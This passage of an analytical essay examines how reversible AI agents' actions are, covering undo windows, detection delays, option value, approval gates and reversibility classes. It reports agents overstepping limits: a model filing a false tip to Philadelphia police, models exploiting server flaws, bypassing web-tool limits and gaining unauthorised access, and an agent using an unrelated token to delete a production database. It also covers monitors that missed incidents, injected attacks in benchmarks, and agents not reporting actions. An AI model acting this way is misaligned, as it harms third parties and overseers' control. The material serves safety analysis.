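Only the ratio of the window *w* to the average delay *t* matters, so doubling the window helps as much as halving the delay. To catch 90% of the errors that people will ever notice, the window must be 2.3 times as long as the average delay. Catching 99% takes a window 4.6 times as long as the delay, so with an average delay of 60 days, deleted files must be kept for about nine months. A longer window doesn't help with errors that nobody ever notices.

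In the folder example, with a half-minute undo and a 30-day bin, if people notice every error after five days on average, the agent needs to be only 24% sure before deleting a file. If the average delay is 60 days, it needs to be 95% sure. If people notice promptly but miss 55% of wrong deletions entirely, it needs to be 94% sure, and keeping files in the bin for ever would not change this.

Real delays often don't follow the pattern the formula assumes. People usually discover that a file is missing when they try to use it. If the colleague opens the report once a quarter, on day 90, they will always find the error too late to recover the file from a 30-day bin, whereas the formula with a 90-day average gives a 28% chance of finding it in time. A team that goes through the bin every Friday would do better than the formula suggests, since no error could go unnoticed for more than a week.

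An average can also hide two different kinds of error. Suppose people notice 80% of wrong actions after about a day and the other 20% after about 300 days. The average delay is 61 days, from which the formula gives a detection rate of 39% for a 30-day backup. The true rate is 82%, because people catch nearly all the obvious errors and hardly any of the obscure ones in that time. Tripling the backup to 90 days raises the rate only to 85%. A developer who knew only the average would expect far more from the longer backup.

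The window may also close unpredictably before the bin empties, for example when a colleague sends out a report based on the wrong copy. If the length of the window is itself exponentially distributed, averages *w* and is independent of when people notice the error, the detection rate becomes *q* × *w* ÷ (*w* + *t*). With an average window of 30 days and an average delay of five, the rate is 86% at best, compared with over 99% for a window that always lasts exactly 30 days. A long average window gives less protection than it seems to because some windows close almost immediately.

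### The tip to the Philadelphia police

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes an error by one of Anthropic's own models that went unnoticed for weeks. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18, 2026, the model came to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about open homicide cases, and filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about one of the murders. The police didn't know about this until Anthropic told them on October 7. They then found the tip in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

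Eighty-one days passed between the tip and the notification, including whatever time Anthropic took to report the tip after finding it, so the delay before anyone noticed was probably somewhat shorter. It was still far too long for an action of this kind. Telling the police to ignore a false tip corrects the error almost completely if no investigator has read it yet. After that, the tip may already have taken up detectives' time or raised a family's hopes. If investigators usually read tips within two days and Anthropic usually took 81 days to report a false one, the formula would give a detection rate of about 2%. In this case the error could still be corrected because the tip had been marked as spam, which had nothing to do with Anthropic's oversight.

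Anthropic kept transcripts of its evaluations, and the police website kept the tip. A person who read the right transcript could have judged the action without repeating any work, since a model running a test plainly has no information about a murder. But that transcript was hard to find among so many. The delay may also have been longer than it would be in ordinary use, because no user was waiting for the result as the manager waits for a tidy folder.

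Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. In some, the model exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, or used link-shortening services to bypass the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judges that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

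*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that most of the incidents came to light in a review of transcripts that began in July. The review first looked for serious incidents, starting with cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic later widened it to include milder ones. Rijo notes that the company did not publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. The report therefore shows that silent errors of this kind happen, but nobody can calculate a detection rate from it.

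Anthropic notified the agencies, briefed the White House and began changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring software reliably catches such actions. The police asked technology companies to prevent their systems from submitting false information. Both responses favour prevention. Anthropic had complete transcripts and capable models to read them, but it still removed internet access while it doubted its ability to notice errors in time. Most users of agents are less able to notice errors than Anthropic was.

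### Making errors easier to notice

One possible remedy is better summaries. For the folder, ordinary software, rather than the agent, could produce the most useful one by comparing each deleted file with the copy that remains and reporting that eight pairs are identical and three differ. The manager would then have three files to look at instead of eleven. The software examines the files themselves, whereas a summary based on the agent's own account would repeat any mistake in it, as the log of the pizza order did. The summary should also list what the agent looked for and didn't find, since Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people need this information and seldom get it.

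Tests go further because they can make a silent error visible, and people in *Looks Fine to Me* readily dealt with visible errors. A rule that stops the agent whenever a supposed duplicate differs from the remaining copy would have saved the comments. But somebody has to think of the rule in advance, and a test that covers only part of the job can make matters worse if people take a pass as proof that the whole job is right. Several participants did this despite a warning in the instructions. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that software should show what a passing check establishes and which requirements remain untested, but they have not yet tried this.

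Asking the agent to write the tests is reasonable as long as someone understands what they cover. If the agent misread the request, it may well build the same misreading into its tests.

Automated monitors offer the best hope of shortening the delay, because they can scan far more records for signs of trouble than people can, without the lapses that boredom causes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows both how much they can do and how they fail. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It missed a fourth, from January 2026, because it had overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. Anthropic discovered those transcripts only in August, while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates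 AI models.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. No team of people could have read so much, but finding four known incidents again is weak evidence that a monitor misses few incidents. A search with an independent 80% chance of catching each incident would still find all four 41% of the time. The same caution applies to Anthropic's statement, reported by Rijo, that its new software blocked every case in the October report.

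A monitor also finds only what its designers built it to detect. The police tip was not a break-in, so a search for incidents as serious as a break-in would miss it, however well the search worked.

The speed of monitoring matters as much as its coverage. A weekly scan is fast enough for a bin that keeps deleted files for 30 days, but too slow for a message that people read within minutes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This may be the only kind of monitor that helps when the undo window is very short, but it works by preventing errors rather than by allowing people to correct them later.

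Where the window is longer, even an imperfect monitor helps a lot. Suppose the manager's team would eventually notice every wrong deletion, after 60 days on average, and a monitor can recognise 70% of them, after five days on average. With a 30-day bin, adding the monitor raises the share of errors caught in time from 39% to 82%, and the confidence the agent needs before deleting a file falls from 95% to 85%. Nearly all the errors that are still missed are ones the monitor can't recognise, and these are often errors about what the user wanted. Software can detect that two budgets differ, but not that the agent announced the wrong one as final, unless somebody has written down which one is final.

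## Why irreversible actions call for extra caution

An error may be impossible to repair even if people notice it at once, as with the agent's message about the budget. The argument's first premise, that reversal restores what matters, is false for actions like this, so early detection can only limit the damage.

### What people cannot take back

Disclosure is the clearest example of an irreversible action, as with the client who downloaded the confidential draft. How much it matters depends partly on whether the owner can make the information useless. A leaked password is harmless if its owner changes it before anyone uses it, but a patient can't change a leaked diagnosis.

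Destroying something is irreversible unless a copy survives whatever destroyed the original. A duplicate in the same folder helps if someone deletes the wrong file, but not if an agent deletes the whole folder.

If an agent sends money by mistake, the payer may be able to cancel the payment alone until it completes. After that, somebody else has the money and the payer needs another party's help to get it back, so the payment no longer meets the conditions for exact restoration. A shop may refund a purchase and a card company may reverse a disputed charge, but a fraudster won't return a transfer.

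The physical effects of a command can remain after the command is reversed. Suppose an agent that manages a laboratory's equipment switches off a freezer to save electricity. Anyone can switch it back on in a second, but by morning the samples will have thawed. A log that records only the agent's commands would make this mistake look easy to undo.

Other actions cause harm by leading people to act. Examples include the message about the budget, the false tip to the Philadelphia police, and a wrong price on a website. The agent usually can't see when people start to respond, so neither it nor its user knows when the undo window has closed.

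Undo limits the harm from a mistake that someone notices. Irreversible actions lack that limit, so the caution they deserve depends on how much harm they could do. Sending a thank-you note and permanently deleting an empty file are both irreversible, but neither is serious.

### Why a low rate misleads

Anthropic's study of agent use classed about 0.8% of agents' actions as apparently irreversible. That makes them sound like rare exceptions, but an agent may take a hundred actions in one task. If each has an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance that the task contains at least one is

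1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

so more than half of such tasks would include something that nobody can undo.

The figure of 55% is an illustration that treats actions as independent. Real actions depend on the agent's job, so the real share of tasks with an irreversible action could be well above or below 55%. At a rate of 0.8%, tasks of 100 actions contain 0.8 irreversible actions on average. If no task contained more than one, 80% of tasks would have one. The share would be only 0.8% if the irreversible actions all came from tasks that consisted of nothing else, such as writing individually to a hundred clients.

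When irreversible actions are clustered in a few tasks, it is easier to decide which tasks need close attention. Clustering also makes those tasks more dangerous. For example, an agent sending quotes to a hundred clients will give them all the wrong price if it has misunderstood which price applies.

Irreversible actions tend to come late in a task, because people usually prepare something before they send it, publish it or pay for it. Mistakes from any earlier step can therefore affect the irreversible one. If a message relies on twenty earlier steps, each with an independent 1% chance of introducing an error that nobody catches, it has about an 18% chance of being wrong.

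A small share of actions can also cause a large share of the harm. In the folder example, fixing a wrong deletion took half a minute if somebody noticed it and the bin worked, and an hour if nobody could restore the file. If reversible and irreversible actions go wrong equally often, and people notice every reversible error, the 0.8% of actions that are irreversible cause 49% of the expected time lost. If their share rises to 5%, they cause 86% of it.

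The share of actions that are irreversible should rise as agents move from code to email and purchases. A coding agent spends most of its time reading and editing files, which version control can restore. In correspondence and shopping, the irreversible step is often the purpose of the task. If an agent reads nineteen messages and sends one reply, 5% of its actions are irreversible. If each action independently had a 5% chance of being irreversible, a task of 14 actions would be more likely than not to include at least one irreversible action.

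### What waiting is worth

Economists met the same problem in decisions about land. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry called it the irreversibility effect the same year. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* works through the standard example, a forest that a country could clear for farming. The country knows roughly what the crops will be worth, but not what the forest is worth, since it may contain valuable genetic information. The country can't undo clearing the forest, but if it waits, it can still clear it later, when it knows more.

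The same reasoning applies to an agent deciding whether to delete an old project archive. Deleting it saves 10 units of storage fees and clutter but loses 80 if somebody needs the archive later, which has a probability of 0.1. Suppose keeping the archive for another month costs 1 unit and reveals whether anyone needs it. Suppose also that some systems can undo a deletion for 1 unit, and that the owner gives up the saving if the deletion is undone.

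| Choice | Result if nobody needs the archive (90%) | Result if somebody does (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it permanently | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete it now, with no undo | +10 | −70 | +2 |
| Wait a month, then decide | +9 | −1 | +8 |
| Delete it now, with an undo | +10 | −1 | +8.9 |

If the agent must either delete the archive or keep it permanently, it should delete it, because +2 is better than 0. If the agent can also wait, deleting the archive immediately is a poor choice, even though the archive is no more valuable than before.

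Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, expresses the value of keeping the choice open as the difference between two quantities. In the archive's case it is

E[max(keep, delete)] − max(E[keep], E[delete])

where E means the average over what might happen. The left-hand term is the average result of choosing after learning the answer, which is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The right-hand term is the result of picking whichever option looks better on average beforehand, which is 2. Waiting is therefore worth up to 7, and at a price of 1 it leaves a gain of 6. Fisher shows that this difference can never be negative. It also doesn't depend on any dislike of risk, so even someone who cares only about averages should wait.

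The option to wait changes the advice that Horvitz's rule gives. A right deletion gains 10 and a wrong one loses 70, so the rule's threshold is 70 ÷ 80, or 87.5%, and an agent that is 90% sure should delete the archive. But if the agent can wait a month at a loss of 1, it should delete the archive immediately only if it is more than 98.6% sure that nobody will need it.

The bottom row of the table shows how a good undo can remove the reason to wait. Waiting delays the agent on every archive, but someone has to undo a deletion only for the tenth of archives that turn out to matter. The average loss per archive is therefore 0.1 with undo and 1 with waiting. In general, deleting now with an undo is better than waiting when the probability of needing the undo, multiplied by the loss from using it, is less than the loss from waiting.

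The value of both options depends on finding out in time whether the archive is needed. If only 60% of eventual needs come to light within the month, and the undo also expires after a month, the value of waiting falls to 5.2 and that of deleting with an undo to 6.1. If none do, waiting is worth 1, less than deleting the archive straight away.

Waiting therefore has this value only when the outcome is uncertain, the action is irreversible, and the delay will bring information that could change the decision. An agent that pauses for an hour before sending a message gains nothing if nobody looks at the draft and no new facts arrive. The benefit of the information must also outweigh the harm from the delay. The OECD chapter notes that delaying action on global warming may avoid wasted spending but allow irreversible warming to build up. Similarly, an agent that waits for more evidence before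 blocking a fraudulent transfer may find that the money has gone.

The basic result concerns all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to clear the forest or whether to delete the archive. It is less certain for decisions about how much to do. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

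Delay also doesn't make up for a bad estimate of what is at stake. The OECD chapter cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but the value of waiting mattered considerably less than valuing the forests properly. In the archive example, the case for waiting depends mostly on correctly estimating the loss at 80. An agent that believes the loss would be 8 will calculate that deleting the archive gains 2 even if somebody turns out to need it. Nothing it could learn by waiting would change its decision, so it will delete the archive at once.

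### Nine seconds in April

On Friday, 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. The database held the data those firms were using. The company's founder described what happened in a post on X (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

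The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software, when it ran into a mismatch in its login credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. To do so, it searched for an access token, a digital key that lets one program give instructions to another, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. The agent sent a single command, and Railway's system deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

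PocketOS had backups of the volume, but according to Crane, Railway stored them in the volume itself, so they disappeared with it. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. Railway's dashboard, the web page where people manage their projects, let users undo a deletion within 48 hours, but the programming interface that the agent used had no undo option. Railway also kept "disaster backups" at another site for hardware failures and natural disasters.

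Railway recovered the data from the disaster backups. More than 30 hours after the deletion, it still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover anything. Crane announced the recovery on Monday 27 April. Railway's account (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*) confirms that the customer has all its data back. It differs slightly on the ordinary backups, which it describes as having looked unavailable in the interface after the deletion. Either way, Crane couldn't use them when they were needed.

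Crane noticed the deletion quickly and contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, far sooner than people notice most silent errors. But for about three days nobody outside Railway could reverse it, and the rental firms had to open on Saturday without records of the customers arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping them reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The records were restored on Monday, too late to prevent Saturday's disruption.

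It was hard for anyone to know whether the deletion was reversible. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that deleting a database volume was the most irreversible action possible. This turned out to be wrong about the data. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* notes that such statements are generated text and don't show that the model understood the consequences. Eleven days earlier, a Railway employee had also told a customer that a deletion was immediate and permanent. The customer, antjanlaban (2026), had deleted the wrong volume with the same command and asked for any surviving copy in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's help forum. The thread records no recovery, although Railway says it keeps disaster backups even for customers who haven't set up their own.

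Customers could undo the same command for two days if they gave it from the dashboard, but not if it went through the programming interface. In that case, the provider could sometimes undo it using copies it kept for another purpose. Nobody could have worked this out from the command alone. This is also a reason to treat the 0.8% figure cautiously, since any such classification has to judge reversibility from the record of an action. Railway has since given deletions through the programming interface the same 48-hour delay, and now delays deleting the backups too.

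### The lost television season

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition. According to the newspaper's sources, the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server that held the edited episodes. The report, summarised in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), put the loss at many hundreds of days of work. The story spread quickly as an example of an agent out of control.

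The claim that an AI agent deleted the season appears to be wrong. Priestley (2026) reported five days later, in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, that the broadcaster, TV4, had investigated and found that human error caused the deletion and that no AI was involved. An earlier article, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026), had noted that the first denial by TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, did not rule out all use of AI. TV4 commissioned the series and has an interest in how the story is told, but its investigation contradicts the claim about the agent, which rests on unnamed sources.

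The incident is still useful evidence about recovery, because a deleted file is equally hard to restore whether a person or an agent deleted it. Lindqvist said that the backup system hadn't worked, but none of the reports explains why. The finished version was lost, but the raw footage survived, so Mastiff could edit the whole season again. The premiere, planned for 22 November, moved to 2027.

Lindqvist said the only problem was the lost time, because the raw material still existed. This is forward recovery. Viewers will get a season, probably much like the lost one, after months of work by the editors. At PocketOS, Crane rebuilt the bookings from payment histories and emails. In both cases, people could partly replace what was lost because the material needed to rebuild it existed elsewhere.

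The command that deleted PocketOS's original data could also delete its ordinary backups, while Mastiff's backup did not work when somebody needed it. Extra copies don't solve the first problem if one instruction can delete them all. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes a fund with $124 billion whose data Google's cloud service deleted. Google had kept copies in more than one place, but the deletion removed those too, and a backup with a different company saved the data. To find out whether a backup works, somebody has to practise restoring data from it before an accident. An agent therefore learns very little about whether a deletion is safe from a settings page that shows backups are on.

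### When reversible steps add up

An agent can also produce an irreversible result through steps that each look reversible. Suppose the agent tidying the shared folder notices on Friday that storage is running low. It shortens the time that the bin keeps deleted files from thirty days to one, then moves the eleven supposed duplicates there. Anyone could change the setting back or restore the files that day, but by Monday the bin has permanently deleted them.

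Steps that can each be undone on their own can become irreversible together when one step removes something needed to undo another. This could not happen if every step kept its own exact inverse, because people could always undo the steps in reverse order, back to the start. Shortening the retention period took away most of the time available to undo deletions, but a check of only the setting or only the deletions would have found no harm.

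Actions that are each harmless or reversible can together cause a permanent loss. Deleting one of two identical files loses nothing, because the other remains. But if two agents each delete a different copy at the same time, each expecting the other copy to remain, they destroy the document. Similarly, if a system keeps the last hundred versions of a file, an agent can undo any one edit, but after enough edits the history no longer includes the version the user wrote.

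Information can accumulate in the same way. An agent might tell a supplier which week a manager is away, and later give the same supplier the manager's home address for a delivery. Each disclosure may be acceptable on its own, but the supplier can work out from the two when the house is empty.

Judging actions one at a time makes an agent's work look easier to undo than it is. Someone has to assess what people could still restore after the whole sequence, and this changes as the agent works.

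### Corrections that other people pay for

Even when a user can correct a mistake easily, the correction may cause problems for someone else. For example, while Crane waited for Railway that weekend, PocketOS sensibly restored its three-month-old backup so that its customers could work again. Firms that had signed up during those three months had no accounts in the restored database, but the payment service Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected the discrepancies to take weeks to clear up.

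Correcting a message has a similar effect on a smaller scale. Suppose an agent tells 200 people the wrong time for a meeting. The manager can send a correction in one minute, but if each recipient spends half a minute reading it and changing a calendar, that takes them 100 minutes in total. Anyone who has already booked a train has a further problem that the manager may never hear about.

Easy reversal can even encourage people to burden others in this way. An agent looking for a restaurant could book five tables, let its user choose one, and cancel the other four without charge. The user could reverse every booking, but the restaurants would have turned other guests away in the meantime and might not fill the tables at short notice. This hardly matters if one person does it occasionally, but if agents do it for millions of people, restaurants will probably demand deposits, making bookings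 harder to reverse for everybody.

How easy an action is for the user to undo can therefore be a bad guide to how freely an agent should act. In the folder example, the agent needed 53% confidence to delete a file when only the manager's losses counted, and 92% when a colleague's losses counted too. The manager and the colleague worked together and could have agreed on how to treat each other's files, but restaurants and rental customers have no say in how somebody else's agent weighs their time.

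### Training agents to keep options open

Researchers have tried to make agents avoid irreversible states in general, without a list of forbidden actions. Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from numerical rewards.

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed subtracting a penalty from an agent's reward when its action makes other states of the world harder to reach. A state's reachability is close to 1 if the agent could get there quickly, and 0 if it could never get there. The penalty averages, over all possible states, how much lower reachability is than if the agent had done nothing at that step.

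A folder that can hold three particular files has eight possible states, since each file is either present or absent. If we ignore how long changes take, an agent that starts with all three files can reach every state. After it permanently deletes one file, it can reach only the four states without that file, so the average loss of reachability is one half. Permanently deleting a second file leaves two reachable states and raises the total loss to three quarters. Moving a file to a bin from which the agent can restore it causes no loss.

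The comparison with doing nothing matters because the world also changes by itself. An agent that tries to keep everything as it was at the start has a reason to interfere with other people. In one of the researchers' test worlds, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a person who will eat it, and an agent that compares the world with its starting state takes the sushi off the belt to prevent an irreversible change. In an office, such an agent might stop the manager from sending an email.

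In *Leave no Trace* (2017), Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues trained agents both to do a task and to return to the starting position. Before each action, the agent estimated its chance of getting back, and if that was too low, it abandoned the attempt and returned. This reduced how often someone had to reset the simulated robots. Some resets were still needed because an agent that learns by experience which states it can't leave has to enter some of them, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a company's database.

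A more recent system adds an explicit undo. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, have the agent keep a score for every action in every situation, based on how often it has got back to the earlier situation within a set number of steps. The reward for an action falls as this score falls:

adjusted reward = reward − *λ* × (1 − score)

where *λ* sets how much irreversibility matters. If an action's expected result turns out much worse than the agent had estimated, the system also returns the agent to the previous state. In a small grid world with a cliff, this reduced falls by over 99.8% and raised the average reward by 55%. In a simulated taxi task, it reduced illegal moves by at least 99.9%. Tests with parts of the system removed showed that most of the benefit came from the rollback.

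That last finding limits what the results mean for irreversible actions. The rollback works because the simulator lets the agent return to where it was, whatever it has just done. The experiment therefore shows the value of having an undo, but gives little evidence about what an agent should do without one. The score also makes an action look irreversible if the agent could easily have reversed it but never had a reason to, because it measures how often the agent did go back. And a shared folder, unlike a square on a grid, hardly ever returns to exactly the same state.

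A broader objection to all these methods is that some irreversible actions are exactly what the user wants. People ask agents to send messages, pay bills and publish pages, and an agent that avoided everything permanent could prepare these tasks but never finish them. Adjusting the size of the penalty doesn't solve this. A penalty small enough to let the agent send a wanted message may also let it delete an archive the user wants to keep, because the penalty depends on how many states an action closes off, not on whether anyone cares about them. In the three-file folder, deleting a worthless duplicate incurs the same penalty as deleting the only copy of a contract.

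Sometimes a request is meant to be irreversible. If a former client asks a firm to erase their personal records, moving the files to a recycle bin leaves them available to anyone who can open it. Backups that would let the firm recover from a mistaken deletion also keep copies of the records.

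## Sorting actions by how far they can be undone

The usual way to handle irreversible actions is to let an agent take reversible actions freely and hold the rest for approval. *Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes a typical version. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions by itself. It also takes medium-risk actions by itself, but the system notifies its operator. A person must approve high-risk or irreversible actions before the agent takes them.

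Somebody has to label each action the agent can take and choose a default for unlabeled actions. They also need a gate, software that checks the label before an action runs and either allows the action or holds it. AWS recommends a time limit on each approval request, after which another reviewer takes over or the agent falls back on a safe option. Without a limit, an absent reviewer could stall the agent indefinitely.

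Labels are patchy. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting AI systems to other software. It lets developers add hints that mark a tool as read-only or destructive. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) collected these hints for 98,291 tools and found that about a quarter had none. One publisher supplied 45% of the tools and filled in every hint. Among the rest, 47% had no hints. Only 12.9% of all the tools had a usable hint about whether their changes were destructive, since that hint means nothing on a tool marked read-only.

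An application's default settings strongly affect whether a destructive tool can run without approval. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) paired a sample of destructive tools with 25 open-source applications that run agents. In 60.7% of the pairs, the tool could run under the default settings without anyone's approval. If every application asked about any tool not marked read-only or non-destructive, that share would fall to 5.4%. But the applications would also ask about many more harmless tools. Among tools that a simple search had wrongly flagged as possibly destructive, the share of pairs that prompt the user would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. These are shares of possible combinations, not of the actions that agents take in practice. Still, people pay less attention to prompts when they get more of them, so a cautious default may make their approvals less reliable.

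Better labels would reduce needless prompts, but only if applications used them. In 39 of the 41 applications and developer kits that Yao and colleagues examined, marking a tool as destructive had no effect, because the software would have prompted the user anyway or would never have done so.

In the middle tier, the agent acts and somebody hears about it afterwards, but the agent can't always be relied on to tell them. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on requests that left a question open, for example because a second item also matched. In one condition, four of 13 agents went ahead 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the action was reversible. In another, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user in at most half of the runs where they acted. It therefore seems safer for the gate, rather than the agent, to send the notice, since the gate has a record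 of what it let through.

### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi tried to make such labels more precise. In *Can You Undo It?*, they define five classes by what recovery would take.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example from their registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing to recover | Act freely | Reading from a database |
| R1, restorable | Exact restoration, without anyone's help | Act, then notify | Saving a version ("commit") in Git |
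| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Creating a database table |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time | Closing a browser tab |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall it or make up for it | Never act without authorisation | Running a command that changes a database |

Each tool is classed by the broadest effect it can have. Rules can lower the class for particular arguments, for example when the agent asks a file-editing tool only to preview an edit. Any call that the software doesn't recognise counts as R4. An operator can also have other software save a copy before some actions, so that they count as R1. If the copy fails, the action keeps its original class. Saving a copy can't lower the class of a disclosure. In the version that Waghmare and Sufi tested, the gate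 requires approval for actions classed R2 or higher and leaves R0 and R1 actions to the application's own rules.

They drafted labels for 536 tools with AI help, putting 333 (62.1%) in R0, 31 (5.8%) in R1, 18 (3.4%) in R2, 39 (7.3%) in R3 and 115 (21.5%) in R4. By these labels, only 15% of the 203 tools that can change something are restorable, and 57% are irreversible. A rule that lets agents freely do only what can be undone would then mostly allow reading. But the counts don't show how often agents use each tool, and a coding agent may spend most of its time on a few tools in R1.

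Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. Two lacked enough evidence to rate. Of the other 148, 75 matched the draft label, 67 received a higher class and 6 a lower one.

The labels' match rate of 51% understates agreement across the registry, because the sample contained a far larger share of tools from the middle classes of the scale. Reweighting the results to the registry's mix gives a rate of about 74%. Agreement was high at both ends, where 28 of 34 tools in R0 and 30 of 34 in R4 kept their class. In R1, only one of 31 did, while fifteen moved to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Across the review, differences concerned whether outsiders might see a change, who could reverse it, and whether possible failures should count.

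The disagreement about R1 is the most worrying, because R1 is the only class of changes that the policy lets an agent make without asking and without a budget. A single reviewer who helped design the scheme and saw an AI system's suggestions can't settle which labels are right. But if nearly every tool in the class gets a different label on a second review, the label alone is a poor reason to let an agent act.

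### Replaying recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi also applied the gate to 2,158 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. In 949 of the runs, the testers had planted malicious instructions. Without rerunning the agents, the researchers counted the points at which the gate would have asked for approval, and compared the gate with a simple rule that asks before any action that writes. Once the agent had read some data during a run, the gate treated any later action that could send data out as R4 unless its destination was on an approved list.

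In 29 runs, the researchers could link a successful attack to a particular action. The gate would have flagged that action in all 29 runs, and the read/write rule in 18. The gate flagged the other 11 only because it treated web visits as a possible information leak. When the researchers treated web visits as ordinary reading, the gate also flagged 18.

Sorting actions into five classes did not reduce the number of approval requests on these tasks. In the 1,209 harmless runs, the gate would have made 1,904 requests, compared with 1,895 under the read/write rule, which requires approval before every write. Both come to about 1.57 per run. Treating web visits as ordinary reading would have lowered the gate's total to 1,891. Saving copies before eligible file edits removed one more request.

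The recordings come from a single older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and most of the harmless runs were customer-service tasks for airlines, shops and phone companies. An agent that mostly edits files has more restorable actions and might gain more. Asking a person about an attack stops it only if the person refuses. If people refused only 13.6% of the dangerous actions, as Anthropic's paid testers did, they would have refused about four of the 29.

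### Testing the way back

To label an action R1 is to claim that recovery works, and Waghmare and Sufi tested several such claims. In their file experiments, an agent changed a text file and they then tried to reverse the change in different ways. Restoring the saved copy wiped out any later edit. A second method restored the file only if it was unchanged since the agent's edit, and otherwise left it for a person. A third method compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file. It removed the agent's edit and kept a colleague's if the two were in separate paragraphs, but left the file alone if they were on the same line.

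In the Git experiments, whether a commit could be fully undone depended on conditions that its label left out. The documented way to undo a commit moves the project's history back by one step. After an ordinary commit, this restored everything the researchers measured. When the agent had committed in the middle of a merge (combining two versions of the project), the files came back but Git's record of the unfinished merge did not. When a colleague had added a commit afterwards, the same undo removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's in place. A guard that first checked whether the agent's commit was still the latest blocked the undo, which preserved the colleague's work.

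Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge several limits. They chose the tests to probe particular claims, so the results don't show how often recovery works in general. In the tests, other people's changes came after the agent's but never during the recovery. The gate passed all 738 checks of its rules, but the researchers derived the expected answers from the same rules, so this shows only that the software follows them. They also have no evidence that using the classes reduces harm in practice.

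### Looking for a way back before acting

A fixed label can't take account of a refund deadline that passed this morning. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a gate that looks for a recovery sequence each time an agent proposes a change. It uses a handwritten list of how each tool's effects can be reversed, and checks any conditions against the current records. It then scores each step of the recovery:

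- a reversal with no conditions receives a weight *w* of up to 1, which reflects the list's author's confidence in it
- a reversal with a condition receives *w* if the condition holds now, and 0 if it doesn't
- compensation receives *w* × (1 − loss), where the loss stands for something like a cancellation fee
- an effect that is irreversible or reaches an outside system receives 0

The sequence gets the score of its weakest step. The gate blocks the action if that score is below 0.80 or if the gate finds no complete sequence. For example, if one step scores 0.99 and another is compensation with *w* = 0.95 and a loss of 0.1, the sequence scores 0.855 and the action goes ahead.

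Kang and colleagues tested the gate with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Average task scores rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on the airline tasks, but most did worse on the shop tasks, where GPT-OSS-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The gate had often blocked returns and exchanges there, presumably including some that customers wanted. A version of the gate that asks the customer might avoid this, but the researchers have no reliable comparison for it.

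Searching for a recovery sequence may not have helped even on the airline tasks. In a separate test, Kang and colleagues allowed only reversals with no conditions. The airline had none, so the gate blocked nearly every change, yet the average score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full method. The scores measured completed tasks, not prevented harm, and the gate never carried out the recoveries it found. This omission matters because Waghmare and Sufi's experiments show that a reversal can look complete on paper and still destroy a colleague's work.

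### Edits that skip the check

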